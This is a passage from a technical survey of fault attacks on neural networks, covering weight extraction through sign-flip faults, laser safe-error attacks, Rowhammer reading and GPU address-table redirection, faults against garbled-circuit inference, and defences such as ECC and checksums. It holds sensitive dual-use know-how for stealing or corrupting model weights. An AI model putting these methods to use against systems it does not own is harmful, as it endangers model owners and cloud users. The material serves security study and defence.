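The attacker must know x, and x can't be 0, because flipping the sign of a zero product changes nothing. Breier and colleagues therefore attack only the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are public. Their attacker buys the product legally, runs the public layers on a computer to find x for any image, and picks another image if x is 0. In a deeper secret layer, the attacker would not know x, and the change would also have to pass through later layers before it became visible.

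The fault must also be precise. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic faults in embedded networks, lists parameter recovery as a use of fault attacks, but only when the attacker can control bit flips precisely. The algebra also works for some other faults. If a fault makes the processor skip the multiplication, so that the product counts as 0, the difference is wx and the attacker divides by x instead of 2x. A fault that replaces the product with an unknown random value does not reveal the weight, because the difference then depends on that value too.

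### When the network returns probabilities

Most classifiers return probabilities instead of scores. They calculate them with the softmax function, which gives a class with score y the probability

z = e^y / (e^y + B),

where B adds up e^score for all the other classes. The attacker sees z but not y or B. The odds z / (1 − z), however, equal e^y / B. A fault in a weight that feeds only one class leaves B unchanged, so B cancels when the attacker divides the correct odds by the faulty odds:

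[z / (1 − z)] / [z′ / (1 − z′)] = e^(y − y′) = e^(2wx).

The weight is the natural logarithm of this ratio, divided by 2x. If the neuron above competes with two classes whose scores are 1 and 0, the fault lowers its probability from 0.766 to 0.140. The odds fall from 3.27 to 0.163, a ratio of about 20.1. Its logarithm is 3.00, and dividing by 4 again gives 0.75.

Rounding can spoil this calculation. If the network rounds a probability close to 1 up to exactly 1, then 1 − z is 0 and the odds are undefined. A network that returns only a label gives the attacker no probabilities to calculate with.

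For a last layer with n inputs and m classes, the attack needs mn faults for the weights and m for the biases. A ten-class layer on top of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, so it takes 20,490 faults, or just under six hours at one successful fault per second. A layer on top of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs and would take almost three days.

Breier and colleagues tested the method on 11 public image classifiers with retrained last layers. The error in the recovered weights was at most 10^−13, which they attribute to the precision of the software. They made the sign flips in software, and their only measurement on a chip was an electromagnetic trace of a small network. The trace showed each multiplication separately, which would let an attacker time the faults.

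An attacker in this position could copy the layer without injecting any faults. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, and this difference is a weighted sum of inputs the attacker knows. Each ordinary query therefore gives a set of linear equations. With precise probabilities, 2,049 sufficiently varied images are enough to solve them for the ResNet-50 layer, and the copy returns the same probabilities as the original for every image.

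Faults reveal the exact stored values, which queries alone may not. For example, biases of 0.5 and 0.2 for two classes give the same probabilities as biases of 1.5 and 1.2, so no number of queries can tell them apart. Flipping the sign of the first bias does distinguish them, because it lowers that class's score by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. This information is useful to someone planning bit flips in the original network, though not to someone selling a counterfeit.

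### Compared with differential fault analysis

SNIFF resembles differential fault analysis in that the attacker subtracts a faulty result from a correct one to cancel whatever the fault didn't change. In a cipher, however, the key in the last XOR cancels too, so the attacker has to guess the key and test each guess through the S-box. In a neuron, the secret parameter multiplies a known number, so the difference is proportional to the parameter and the attacker can calculate it directly.

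Attacking the cipher still takes far fewer faults, since two can be enough to recover a whole AES key. An error in a network's last layer affects only one class's score, so each fault reveals one parameter. An attacker targeting the network must also know exactly how the fault changed the product, whereas in AES the faulty byte can take any value.

### Testing stored bits one at a time

A safe-error attack, also used against ciphers, requires even less of the output, since the attacker only needs to see whether a fault changes it. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) applies this attack to networks with 8-bit weights on microcontrollers. In this study, the attacker knows the network's structure, has less than 10% of its training data and sees its class scores as whole numbers from 0 to 127.

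The attacker uses a laser to force one bit of a weight to 1 as the processor reads it. If any of the network's output scores differs from a run without the fault, the bit was 0. If the scores stay the same, either the bit was already 1 or it was 0 and the change didn't affect them. Because the network tolerates some faults in this way, the attack can't recover all of its parameters. AES doesn't have this ambiguity, because one wrong key bit scrambles the output.

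How much rounding hides depends on the input. In a two-class network that scales its probabilities to 127 and rounds them, a class whose score leads by 8 gets 127, and still gets 127 if the lead drops by 0.1. A class that leads by 0.2 gets 70, and raising the lead by 0.1 changes that to 73. Hector and colleagues found the same effect in a digit classifier with 109,184 weights. Test images that split the score between classes revealed an average of 8,438 bits each, compared with 131 for images that gave one class the full 127.

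Random noise made good inputs for the digit classifier, since about 90% of noise images split its scores between classes. But a convolutional network with 89,440 weights, which classifies small photographs, put nearly all the noise images in the same class with high confidence. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts from noise, keeps the images whose scores come closest to a chosen mixture, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs. In simulation, 150 such images revealed 80% of the weights' top bits, and 1,500 revealed 90%.

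Forcing bits to 1 can directly reveal only the zeros, so the attacker has to infer the ones. Setting a high bit changes a weight more than setting a low bit, so if setting a low bit changes the output but setting a higher one doesn't, the higher bit was probably already 1. The weight stored as 50 in the earlier toy neuron is 00110010 in binary. Suppose the output changes when the attacker sets the sign bit or the bits worth 64, 8 or 4, but not when the attacker sets the bits worth 32 or 16. The four bits that changed the output are 0, and the attacker infers that the other two are 1, which puts the weight between 48 and 51. With 5,000 crafted images, this inference raised the share of recovered bits in the convolutional network from 47% to 80%. Fewer than 1% of the inferred bits were wrong.

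The recovered bits alone make a poor copy. When the researchers filled in the missing bits at random, the copied convolutional network was 26% accurate, compared with 79.4% for the original. Training the copy on 8% of the original training data, while keeping each weight within the range its known bits allowed, raised its accuracy to 75.3%. The copy of the digit classifier reached 92.9%, compared with 94.9% for the original. This second result is weaker evidence that the recovered bits help, because a few thousand labelled digits are usually enough to train a good classifier from scratch, and Hector and colleagues don't report results for a copy trained without the recovered bits.

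They also tried the attack with a real laser on a smaller digit classifier. It recovered 90% of the top bits with 15 images in three hours. For this first test they used a white-box setting, and a signal from the chip told the laser when each weight was being loaded. The time needed is

number of images × number of bits × time per run.

Each run took 0.15 seconds. At that speed, testing every bit of the convolutional network would take about five years with 1,500 images, or about six months with 150. An attacker can shorten this by ignoring the low bits and by no longer testing a bit once its value is known, but much larger networks would still take too long to recover.

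Randomness makes the comparison harder, as random padding does in RSA. Hector and colleagues multiplied the values in one layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1 in every run, so the scores varied even without a fault. This lowered the network's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. They estimate that an attacker would need at least 1,000 faulty runs for each image to average out the variation.

### Reading weights through Rowhammer

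*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) reads weights from a server's memory without looking at the network's outputs. Like RAMBleed, the attack infers a secret bit from whether a weak cell in the attacker's own memory flips. RAMBleed needed a copy of the secret on each side of that cell, but machine-learning software keeps only one copy of the weights, so DeepSteal puts a bit the attacker knows on the other side. If the weak cell holds 0 and the known neighbour holds 1, the cell flips when the secret bit is also 1 and stays at 0 otherwise.

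A weak cell reveals only the bit next to it, and just 0.017% of cells on the test machine were weak. The attacker therefore repeats the process over many rounds, with the weights in different places in memory each time. After about 4,000 rounds, the attack had recovered more than 90% of the top bits of ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights. This took 10.4 days when the attacker concentrated on the top bits and 17.3 days otherwise. The faster run also recovered 68% of the other bits, for an overall rate of about 70 bits per second, roughly 20 times RAMBleed's usual speed.

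The attacker again trains a copy from incomplete weights, using about 8% of the training data. For the weight stored as 50, knowing that the top two bits are 0 limits its value to between 0 and 63. Training then minimizes

L + λ × (sum of each weight's distance from the middle of its range),

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets how strongly the second term counts. Fully recovered weights stay fixed, and weights with no recovered top bit train freely. Hector and colleagues took their training method from this work, so the results are easy to compare.

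| Original network | What the attacker had besides 8% of the data | Accuracy of the copy (original) | Agreement with the original | Original's accuracy on adversarial examples made with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Structure only | 72.7% (93.2%) | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Structure and 90% of top bits, through Rowhammer | 88.7% (93.2%) | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| Small convolutional network | Structure and at least 90% of top bits, through simulated safe errors | 75.3% (79.4%) | 85.6% | 1.8% |

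The last column shows the largest gain. The copy built from structure alone was poor at producing images that fool the original, but the copy with stolen top bits was almost as good as the original itself. Stealing only some of those bits helped much less. After 1,500 rounds, or 3.9 days, the ResNet-18 copy was only 77.0% accurate, and the original still classified 54.8% of the adversarial examples correctly.

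Accuracy alone is a weaker argument for the attack. Rakin and colleagues compare DeepSteal with MixMatch, a method for training with few labelled examples. On a wider network, MixMatch reached 93.2% accuracy and 93.9% agreement with the original without any stolen bits, while DeepSteal reached 90.4% and 91.8%. They say an attacker could combine the two methods, but they give no MixMatch result for adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made with DeepSteal cut the original's accuracy to 0.16%.

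### Redirecting memory addresses

Reading a network's parameters one bit at a time is slow because each bit requires a separate physical event. An attacker can avoid this by flipping a bit that controls read permissions.

Each program has its own numbering for memory, and the hardware looks up the real location in a page table. This keeps programs apart, because a program can't reach a location that none of its entries point to. Suppose an attacker's page 5 corresponds to real page 12, or 1100 in binary. If a fault flips the lowest bit of that entry, page 5 now leads to real page 13. The attacker reads page 5 as usual and gets whatever another program has stored there.

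One redirected page gives the attacker access to a few kilobytes or megabytes. If that page contains part of an address table, the attacker can write new entries that point to any page, then copy memory at normal speed without injecting more faults. At 10 GB per second, copying a language model with 16 GB of parameters would take less than two seconds.

GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three attacks from 2026, apply this principle to GPUs. They use Rowhammer to flip bits in address tables so that one program can read another's memory. GPUBreach reports access to both language-model weights and cryptographic keys. BlockJack works similarly, but it alters a table that lists only one server's stored results.

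The differences between a key and a network matter much less here, because the attacker gets the exact stored bits, whatever they represent, without comparing outputs, crafting inputs or training a copy. The number of faults also doesn't grow with the size of the secret. However, the attacker needs to run a program on the machine, and the memory has to be readable once access control fails. If the hardware encrypted each customer's data under a separate key, a redirected page would be unreadable to the attacker.

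### Faults against secure inference

Cryptography can protect a network even when it runs on hardware that the attacker owns. Suppose a clinic wants a diagnosis from a company's network, but the clinic won't reveal its scan and the company won't reveal its weights. They can use secure two-party computation, a protocol that gives the clinic the diagnosis and reveals nothing else to either side.

One such protocol uses garbled circuits. The company breaks its network down into logic operations on single bits and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random-looking label. The clinic processes the labels on its device without knowing what they stand for, and the company lets it translate only the labels of the final output.

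*FaultyGarble* (Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works because the clinic still controls the device. The attacker submits an input of all zeros. Multiplying single bits is the same as the logical AND, and 0 AND w is 0 for any weight bit w, so the normal output reveals nothing. A fault then changes the AND to an XOR. Since 0 XOR w is w, the output becomes the weight bit, and the protocol translates it for the attacker. On the processor studied, the codes for AND and XOR differ in one bit.

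For earlier layers, the attacker must also stop ReLU from turning negative values into 0. The protocol computes ReLU as

(1 − s) AND x,

where s is 1 if x is negative. A fault that changes the subtraction to OR makes the bracket 1 in every case, so x passes through unchanged. The attacker starts with the last layer and works backwards. A weight from an earlier layer reaches the output multiplied by later weights that the attacker already knows, and division recovers it. For example, if the later weights multiply to 1.5 and the output is 0.9, the weight is 0.6.

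Cut-and-choose, a common safeguard against cheating, doesn't prevent this. The company builds many copies of the circuit and opens some of them for inspection, which proves that the company was honest but doesn't check whether the clinic's processor carried out the operations correctly.

A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 100,480 weights. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that copying it takes one query per weight and 200,832 faults. The query-only attack by Carlini and colleagues needed about 30 times as many queries for an unprotected network of this size. Depth does not affect the query complexity of Hashemi and colleagues' attack, but by their formula the number of faults grows with the square of the number of layers, although they say that depth does not affect the attack's complexity.

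Hashemi and colleagues simulated faults in a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. With a real laser, they changed only one AND to XOR in the last layer, on an FPGA configured as a simple processor. They expect the method to extend to the other layers, but did not test it there with the laser. The attack works only if the altered operation produces labels that the protocol accepts. The researchers name two protocols, MiniLEGO and TinyLEGO, that would make such labels invalid but require much more communication between the parties.

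### When faults beat queries and measurement

Queries are the better choice for a small network that returns precise scores, because the attacker can send them from anywhere without special equipment. SNIFF shows that a fault may add little in this case. Faults become more useful when the output is coarse, restricted or protected. DeepSteal doesn't use outputs, and the attack on garbled circuits recovers weights from a network whose owner has already guarded against dishonest clients.

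Reading memory directly with faults also works better on deep networks than querying does. Attackers who rely on queries have mostly copied networks with a few thin layers. DeepSteal recovered top bits of weights in all 21 layers of ResNet-18, because a weight in the tenth layer is no harder to read from memory than one in the first. Safe-error attacks don't have this advantage, because the effect of a changed bit has to survive every later layer to reach the output.

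Passive measurement has the same difficulty with deep layers, and noise and rounding also make it harder. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* describes several obstacles to reading parameters this way even on a microcontroller. A fault attacker can test one chosen bit and get a clear signal whenever the output changes. But measurement doesn't risk crashing or damaging the device, and it is often a necessary first step, since an attacker using SNIFF or the safe-error attack needs to know when each weight is in use.

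Methods that recover parameters one at a time are too slow for large language models. At one fault per second, SNIFF's approach would take about 250 years to recover 8 billion parameters, even if it worked in every layer. At 70 bits per second, DeepSteal would need 58 years to read them in 16-bit format. Stealing only the top bits would be faster, but the attacker would then have to train the rest. For ResNet-18, this took 4,096 labelled photographs, or 8% of the training data. The same share of a language model's training data could be hundreds of billions of words. SNIFF, the safe-error attack and DeepSteal were all tested only on image classifiers.

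Redirecting addresses avoids this arithmetic, so GPUBreach is the most serious of these attacks for the owner of a large model. Even so, access to the weights in a GPU's memory is not enough to steal a commercial model. The largest models are divided among many GPUs, and a program that can read one GPU's memory gets only that GPU's share. The attacker also has to send the data out of the operator's network. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 22 hours, and an operator who monitors outgoing traffic could notice it.

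## What attackers have achieved on real hardware

Many of the attacks described so far have been tested only in software. Researchers simulate a fault by loading a network's parameters, changing some of them and running the network. This can show how much damage a fault would do, but not whether anyone can cause that fault on real hardware.

### What simulations assume

Real equipment gives attackers less control in every respect than the simplest simulations, which let them change any bit, in either direction and at any moment, without changing anything else. Rowhammer works only on weak memory cells and often flips bits the attacker did not target, some lasers can set bits but not clear them, and a pulse meant to change one value may crash the device.

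Timing the fault is also difficult. Dumont and colleagues point out that a network's running time varies with its input, so an attacker who wants to hit one of the last layers can't easily tell when it will run.

In simulations, every fault succeeds. If a real fault works nine times in ten and an attack needs 13 in the same run, all 13 succeed in about 25% of runs (0.9^13). Unreliable faults matter less for attacks on stored weights, because an attacker can keep hammering until a bit flips. DeepHammer and CoarseHammer both ruined networks by flipping bits in real memory.

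### Laser faults on activation functions

The first physical experiment, *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018), used a very small network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The network was random, so it did no useful task. It ran on an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino Uno hobby board. The researchers opened the chip and made the processor skip an instruction by firing a laser at it while it computed a hidden neuron's activation function.

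The effect of the fault depended on the activation function. With ReLU, the processor skipped a jump and ran the code that sets the output to 0. With the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), it skipped the step that makes the exponent negative and computed 1 / (1 + e^x) instead, which changes an output y to 1 − y. For x = 2, the output is 0.12 instead of 0.88. With tanh, y becomes −y. The researchers got no usable fault from softmax, because the device returned either nothing or invalid values.

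They then simulated these faults in digit classifiers with four hidden layers. To misclassify more than half of the images, an attacker had to hit at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer with sigmoid or tanh, and three quarters with ReLU. ReLU may need more faults because a fault doesn't change a neuron that already outputs 0. In a layer of 80 neurons, the attacker would need 40 or 60 successful faults in one run. The laser experiment injected only one fault into each function, so it is weak evidence that an attacker could inject that many.

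### Skipping one instruction

Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, attacked a complete trained network. It had 70,914 parameters of 8 bits each, sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes, and ran on a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller. The researchers used a laser in some tests and an electromagnetic pulse in others to make the processor skip or alter a single instruction, and compared the results with simulations. The table gives the network's accuracy on 100 images. With no fault injected, it classified 77 of them correctly.

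| Target of the fault | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the first neuron in a layer | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Bias of the second neuron | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Bias of the third neuron | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Bias of the fourth neuron | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| ReLU in the same layer | 74% | 74% | 61% |

In the simulated bias attack, the processor stored a memory address in place of the bias, which gave the neuron a far larger bias. The laser had a similar effect. When the first neuron's bias was altered, the network labelled about half of the images as T-shirts.

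Simulation predicted the laser results almost exactly but was less reliable for electromagnetic pulses. In the ReLU test, the real pulse sometimes also set positive outputs to 0, which the simulation had not included, and it did more damage than the simulated fault. Simulations can therefore underestimate the effect of an attack as well as overestimate it.

Another test targeted the loop that applies the first layer's 32 kernels to the image. One instruction sends the processor back to start the next kernel, and skipping it ends the loop early. If the loop ended after the first kernel, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. If it ended at the 17th, simulated accuracy stayed between 75% and 82%, depending on the test images, so the later kernels contributed little.

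Ending the loop at the very start made the network repeat its previous answer, because the memory still held results from the previous image. A device that had just recognised its owner could then accept a stranger, and the next normal run would overwrite the evidence.

A single fault was enough here because the skipped instruction controlled many kernels or produced an enormous bias. In DeepLaser's simulations, each fault affected only one neuron's activation function, so the attack needed dozens.

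Gaine and colleagues timed each pulse using a signal from their program, which a real attacker would lack. Even so, aiming the laser at later passes through the loop was so difficult that they tested it only on the first kernel, and the electromagnetic pulses often froze or restarted the device. They suggest that an attacker could time the pulses from the chip's own emissions, but they left this for later work.

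### One pulse and four number formats

An electromagnetic pulse can also damage stored weights. For *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou stored pieces of four image classifiers, each in four number formats, on a separate 4 MB memory chip. They fired one pulse at the chip, then ran the network with the damaged piece on an undisturbed GPU.

One pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits, or at least two million in a full 4 MB. The pattern of damage stayed nearly the same over several days, and the pulse often overwrote stretches of memory with the same value. This doesn't fit the usual fault models, because the attacker can't choose which bits change but can predict where the damage will fall.

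The table shows the results for VGG-11, the largest of the four networks. Its accuracy without faults was about 68% in every format.

| Format | Pulse in the first piece | Pulse in a middle piece | Pulse in the last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| 8-bit integer | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| 4-bit integer | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

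In the 32-bit format, about 1.3% of the weights in a damaged piece became NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads through the following layers. Integer formats have no NaN and limit how large a wrong weight can be.

The researchers recommend 8-bit integers as the best compromise between accuracy and resistance. However, much of VGG-11's resistance comes from one layer with about 100 million weights, of which a single pulse changes only about 0.6%. When the pulse hit the first piece, accuracy fell to chance in every integer network for which the paper lists this result. The format therefore helps against a badly aimed pulse, but not against an attacker who knows where the first layers are stored.

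### Faults between users of one chip

A remote attacker has to run something on the victim's hardware because they can't fire a pulse at it. On a shared FPGA, one user's circuit can lower the supply voltage for everyone else's. *RAM-Jam* (2019), by Alam, Tajik, Ganji and others, did this with memory collisions, in which a circuit writes conflicting values to the same location at the same time. The collisions draw extra current and heat the chip. Breier and Hou classify the resulting errors as execution faults, in which signals arrive too late and the value being processed comes out wrong.

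Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori used the same kind of fault against AES in *FPGAhammer*, remotely causing voltage faults suitable for differential fault analysis. Many such attacks use large numbers of ring oscillators, simple circuits that switch constantly. Cloud operators can detect and ban these, so *Remote and Stealthy Fault Attacks on Virtualized FPGAs* instead uses circuits that look harmless, including copies of AES itself, to recover an AES key.

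These results only partly apply to neural networks. Late signals can change a network's answers. Gaine and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which clock glitches made a network on an FPGA misclassify images. But differential fault analysis can use a random wrong byte, while a network tolerates many random errors, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs more control than a drop in voltage usually gives.

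### Bit flips in GPU memory

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused the first Rowhammer flips in a GPU's memory. They attacked the Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. They found eight flips in four of the memory's banks, the blocks that make up a memory chip. Those four banks are only about 1% of the card's memory, so the whole card probably has hundreds of bits that can flip.

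The researchers flipped a single bit in each of five ImageNet classifiers, the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight, and accuracy fell below 1% in all five. In the example they highlight, it fell from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammered the same kind of memory much more intensively. It tested four banks on each of four cards with error correction switched off. The last column counts 16-byte blocks that contained two flips.

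| Card | Attack | Flips per GB | Blocks with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GPUHammer | 16 | 0 |
| RTX A6000 | GPUThor | 114,488 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | GPUThor | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | GPUThor | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | GPUThor | 72,768 | 13 |

The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 7,200 times. This brings the flip rate in GPU memory close to that in ordinary computer memory, where the best attack has produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. The extra flips also make attacks faster. With error correction off, GPUThor took over a computer containing an A6000 in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method.

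### How error correction works and fails

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by recommending error-correcting codes (ECC), which can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. A small code with four data bits and four check bits works on the same principle.

Seven of the bits are numbered 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the rest hold data. The memory sets the check bits so that XORing the position numbers of all the 1s gives 0. If the data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 are 1, 0, 1 and 1, then 3 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 7 = 2, so the memory puts a 1 in position 2 to bring the XOR to 0. The eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. When the memory reads the block, it repeats both calculations.

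| Flipped positions | XOR of positions | Number of 1s | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Even | None needed |
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | Even | Reports an error that it can't correct |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7 | Odd | Flips bit 7, which was correct |

In the last row, the memory cannot distinguish the three flips from a single flip in position 7. It flips that bit as a correction and reports success, but four bits of the block are wrong, including three of the four data bits.

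Nvidia has not published its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer that it protects each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data with 8 check bits. This can't be quite right, because a code that corrects any one-bit flip and detects any two-bit flip in that much data needs at least 9 check bits. But their experiments show that the card responds to one, two and three flips much as the small code does.

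ECC was a good defence against GPUHammer because flips were so rare. If n flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is

n(n − 1) / (2W).

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, so GPUHammer's two flips per bank had about a one in eight million chance of landing in the same block. On the A5000, GPUThor caused 23,597 flips per bank among 4.2 million blocks. The formula predicts 66 shared blocks per bank, or about 265 in four banks, close to the 306 the researchers found. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips, a defence that had seemed secure failed once the attack caused enough flips.

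### What the multi-bit errors allow

Across the four cards, with ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 double-bit errors and 2 triple-bit errors, in patterns that ECC could not have corrected. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) mistakenly says that ECC was on. They could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't let them switch it on. In that test, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it miscorrected without an alarm.

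A detected double-bit error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers could cause about one an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the card is unavailable for more than a fifth of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

Miscorrected triple-bit errors are rarer but more dangerous, because the program continues with wrong data. Lin and colleagues used the one such error they found to corrupt an address table, as GPUBreach had done without ECC, and gained full control of the host computer. Double-bit errors could sometimes be used in the same way, because programs on the GPU keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after the card detects the error. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions for this attack.

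None of these errors lets an attacker rewrite weights at will. To change a weight without triggering an alarm, an attacker needs three cells that flip in the same block, in positions where the changes are useful. The error-correcting code then flips a fourth bit that the attacker can't choose freely. The ECC test found only one silent error in four banks, or about half a gigabyte of memory. Double-bit errors are more common, but they stop the card almost at once, and the operator then has to reload the weights. The researchers did not try to change any weights.

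An attacker could still reach the weights indirectly, either by controlling the address tables and overwriting any weight with an ordinary write instruction, or by controlling the host and replacing the model file. ECC did not prevent this level of access on the A6000, but the researchers demonstrated it on one card, in a machine they did not share with other customers, after about four days of searching for usable errors.

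### Which machines are exposed

GPUThor caused no flips on the other types of card the researchers tested, including cards with GDDR6X, newer cards with GDDR6, and cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most large data-centre GPUs use. The Next Web reports they found none on GDDR7 either. GPUHammer had also failed on an RTX 3080 and an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM.

These memories may still be vulnerable even though no flips were visible. The newest types correct errors inside the memory chip, which may hide single flips. Lin and colleagues argue that silent triple-bit errors would also defeat the ECC on the A100 and later server GPUs, but an attacker would first have to cause such errors in HBM.

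The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's card, either by sharing the card in the cloud or by getting code onto the victim's machine. A company that rents a whole card and runs only its own code is much less exposed. The Next Web points out that many AI developers download and run software packages and models from the internet, and these could contain an attack.

The researchers reported GPUThor to Nvidia and the major cloud companies in April 2026. According to The Next Web, Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August. Nvidia advises customers to use ECC together with an IOMMU (hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach), monitor error reports and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers say that a software update can't fully fix existing cards. They plan to release their attack code on 15 November 2026.

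Attackers have long used faults to bypass security checks outside the laboratory. In 2011, for example, hobbyists used a glitch to make the Xbox 360 games console run unauthorised software. None of the experiments on neural networks described here involved a real victim, and The Next Web mentions no known use of GPUThor by criminals. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since an attack can look like an accidental fault.

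### Are fault attacks practical?

Breier and Hou argued in 2022 that fault attacks are practical in many situations, especially for an attacker with physical access to the device. Their main evidence is the falling price of equipment. They cite a clock-glitching tool for under $130, a laser setup for under $500, and attacks that used a $30 circuit board to break the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors.

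For attacks on neural networks, the precision of the equipment matters as much as its price. Gaine and colleagues put the cost of their laser bench at about €100,000 and their electromagnetic bench at about €30,000, and they still needed a timing signal from the device. Breier, Kučerák and Hou used a much cheaper setup, a pulse generator mounted on a 3D printer, but each pulse changed millions of bits. Such faults are enough to ruin a network but too imprecise to plant a backdoor that depends on one particular bit.

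Breier and Hou also acknowledge that laser attacks require opening the chip, which often makes them impractical outside a laboratory, and that in 2022 there were no remote attacks for most fault models and devices. Plundervolt, one of the few remote attacks that existed, could flip bits by changing a processor's voltage from software, but the attacker couldn't choose which bits. GPUHammer and GPUThor have since filled part of this gap for graphics cards with GDDR6 memory.

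Their conclusion is therefore convincing when the attacker wants to make a small device fail, crash a shared GDDR6 card or ruin a floating-point network on a card without ECC. There is much weaker evidence that an attacker could change selected answers of a large language model on a data-centre GPU. Researchers have simulated such changes with fewer than 50 bit flips, but nobody caused a flip in HBM in these experiments.

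## Detecting and correcting faults in ciphers and in networks

Designers of cryptographic devices have been developing defences against faults for three decades. Some of these also work for neural networks, but others need exact results or an efficient way to check them. Defences designed for networks instead rely on the weights staying the same between inputs and on small errors often being harmless.

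### Defences for ciphers and signatures

A device can compute everything twice and release the result only if both runs agree, which leaves the attacker with no faulty output to study. This takes twice the time, or twice the chip area if two circuits work side by side. The defence fails if the attacker can cause the same fault in both computations. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack that defeated a protected version of AES with simultaneous laser faults.

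An RSA device can detect faults with less computation by verifying its own signature before releasing it. In the earlier example, verifying the faulty signature 48 produces 126 instead of the message 5, so the device would withhold that signature. With the most common public exponent, 65,537, verification takes 17 multiplications, whereas signing takes thousands. Repeating the first fault doesn't help the attacker here, but a second fault might make the processor skip the check.

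Infective computation removes the check that such a fault could skip. The device still computes two results, C and C′, but always releases

C ⊕ f(C ⊕ C′),

where f(0) = 0 and f uses fresh random numbers to scramble any other value. If the results agree, the output is C. If they differ, the output is meaningless and useless for differential fault analysis.

Sensors detect the disturbance that causes a fault rather than the resulting error. *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors* (Köylü, 2023) describes a sensor based on ring oscillators that reacts to changes in the clock signal and supply voltage. Köylü also used neural networks to learn a program's normal sequence of instructions and detect altered ones.

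Ineffective faults get past any defence that reacts only to wrong results, because the attacker learns by seeing which runs pass the check. A sensor can still help, because it reacts to a disturbance whether or not any value changes. Another remedy is to correct errors, not just detect them. A device that computes three times and releases the majority result returns the right ciphertext whether or not a single fault changed anything, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart. However, this triples the amount of computation, and it fails if the attacker can disturb two of the three computations.

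### Which of these work for a network

Running a network twice and comparing the answers catches a transient fault, such as an instruction skipped in one of the runs. It misses a flipped bit in a stored weight because both runs use the same wrong weight and produce the same wrong answer. To catch that, the device would need a second copy of the weights, which doubles the memory as well as the computation for every answer. Köylü proposes selective redundancy as a more efficient way to protect a network.

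A device can rarely verify a network's answer the way it can verify a signature. Infective computation, which scrambles the output when a fault occurs, helps an attacker who wants to ruin the network. Sensors transfer best from ciphers to networks, but one that monitors voltage and clock signals won't detect Rowhammer.

One advantage of networks over ciphers is that a repair doesn't have to be exact. In the toy neuron, flipping the sign bit of the second weight changed it from −0.25 to 1.03 and raised the output from 0.1 to 2.66. If the defender knows which weight is wrong but not its old value, setting it to 0 gives an output of 0.6, which is still wrong but much closer to the original.

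### Checking the stored weights

A defender can detect changes to a network's weights by calculating a checksum over them in advance and comparing it with one calculated later. The simplest checksum is a sum, for example of four weights.

| State of memory | Stored weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50, −25, 3, 12 | 40 |
| First sign bit flipped | −78, −25, 3, 12 | −88 |
| First two sign bits flipped | −78, 103, 3, 12 | 40 |

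A checksum that adds up the weights in a group detects a single sign-bit flip but can miss two. Flipping the sign bit of a positive 8-bit weight lowers it by 128, and flipping that of a negative one raises it by 128, so one flip of each kind in the same group leaves the sum unchanged. A cryptographic hash detects these paired flips, because nobody can find a second set of weights with the same hash, but it takes longer to compute.

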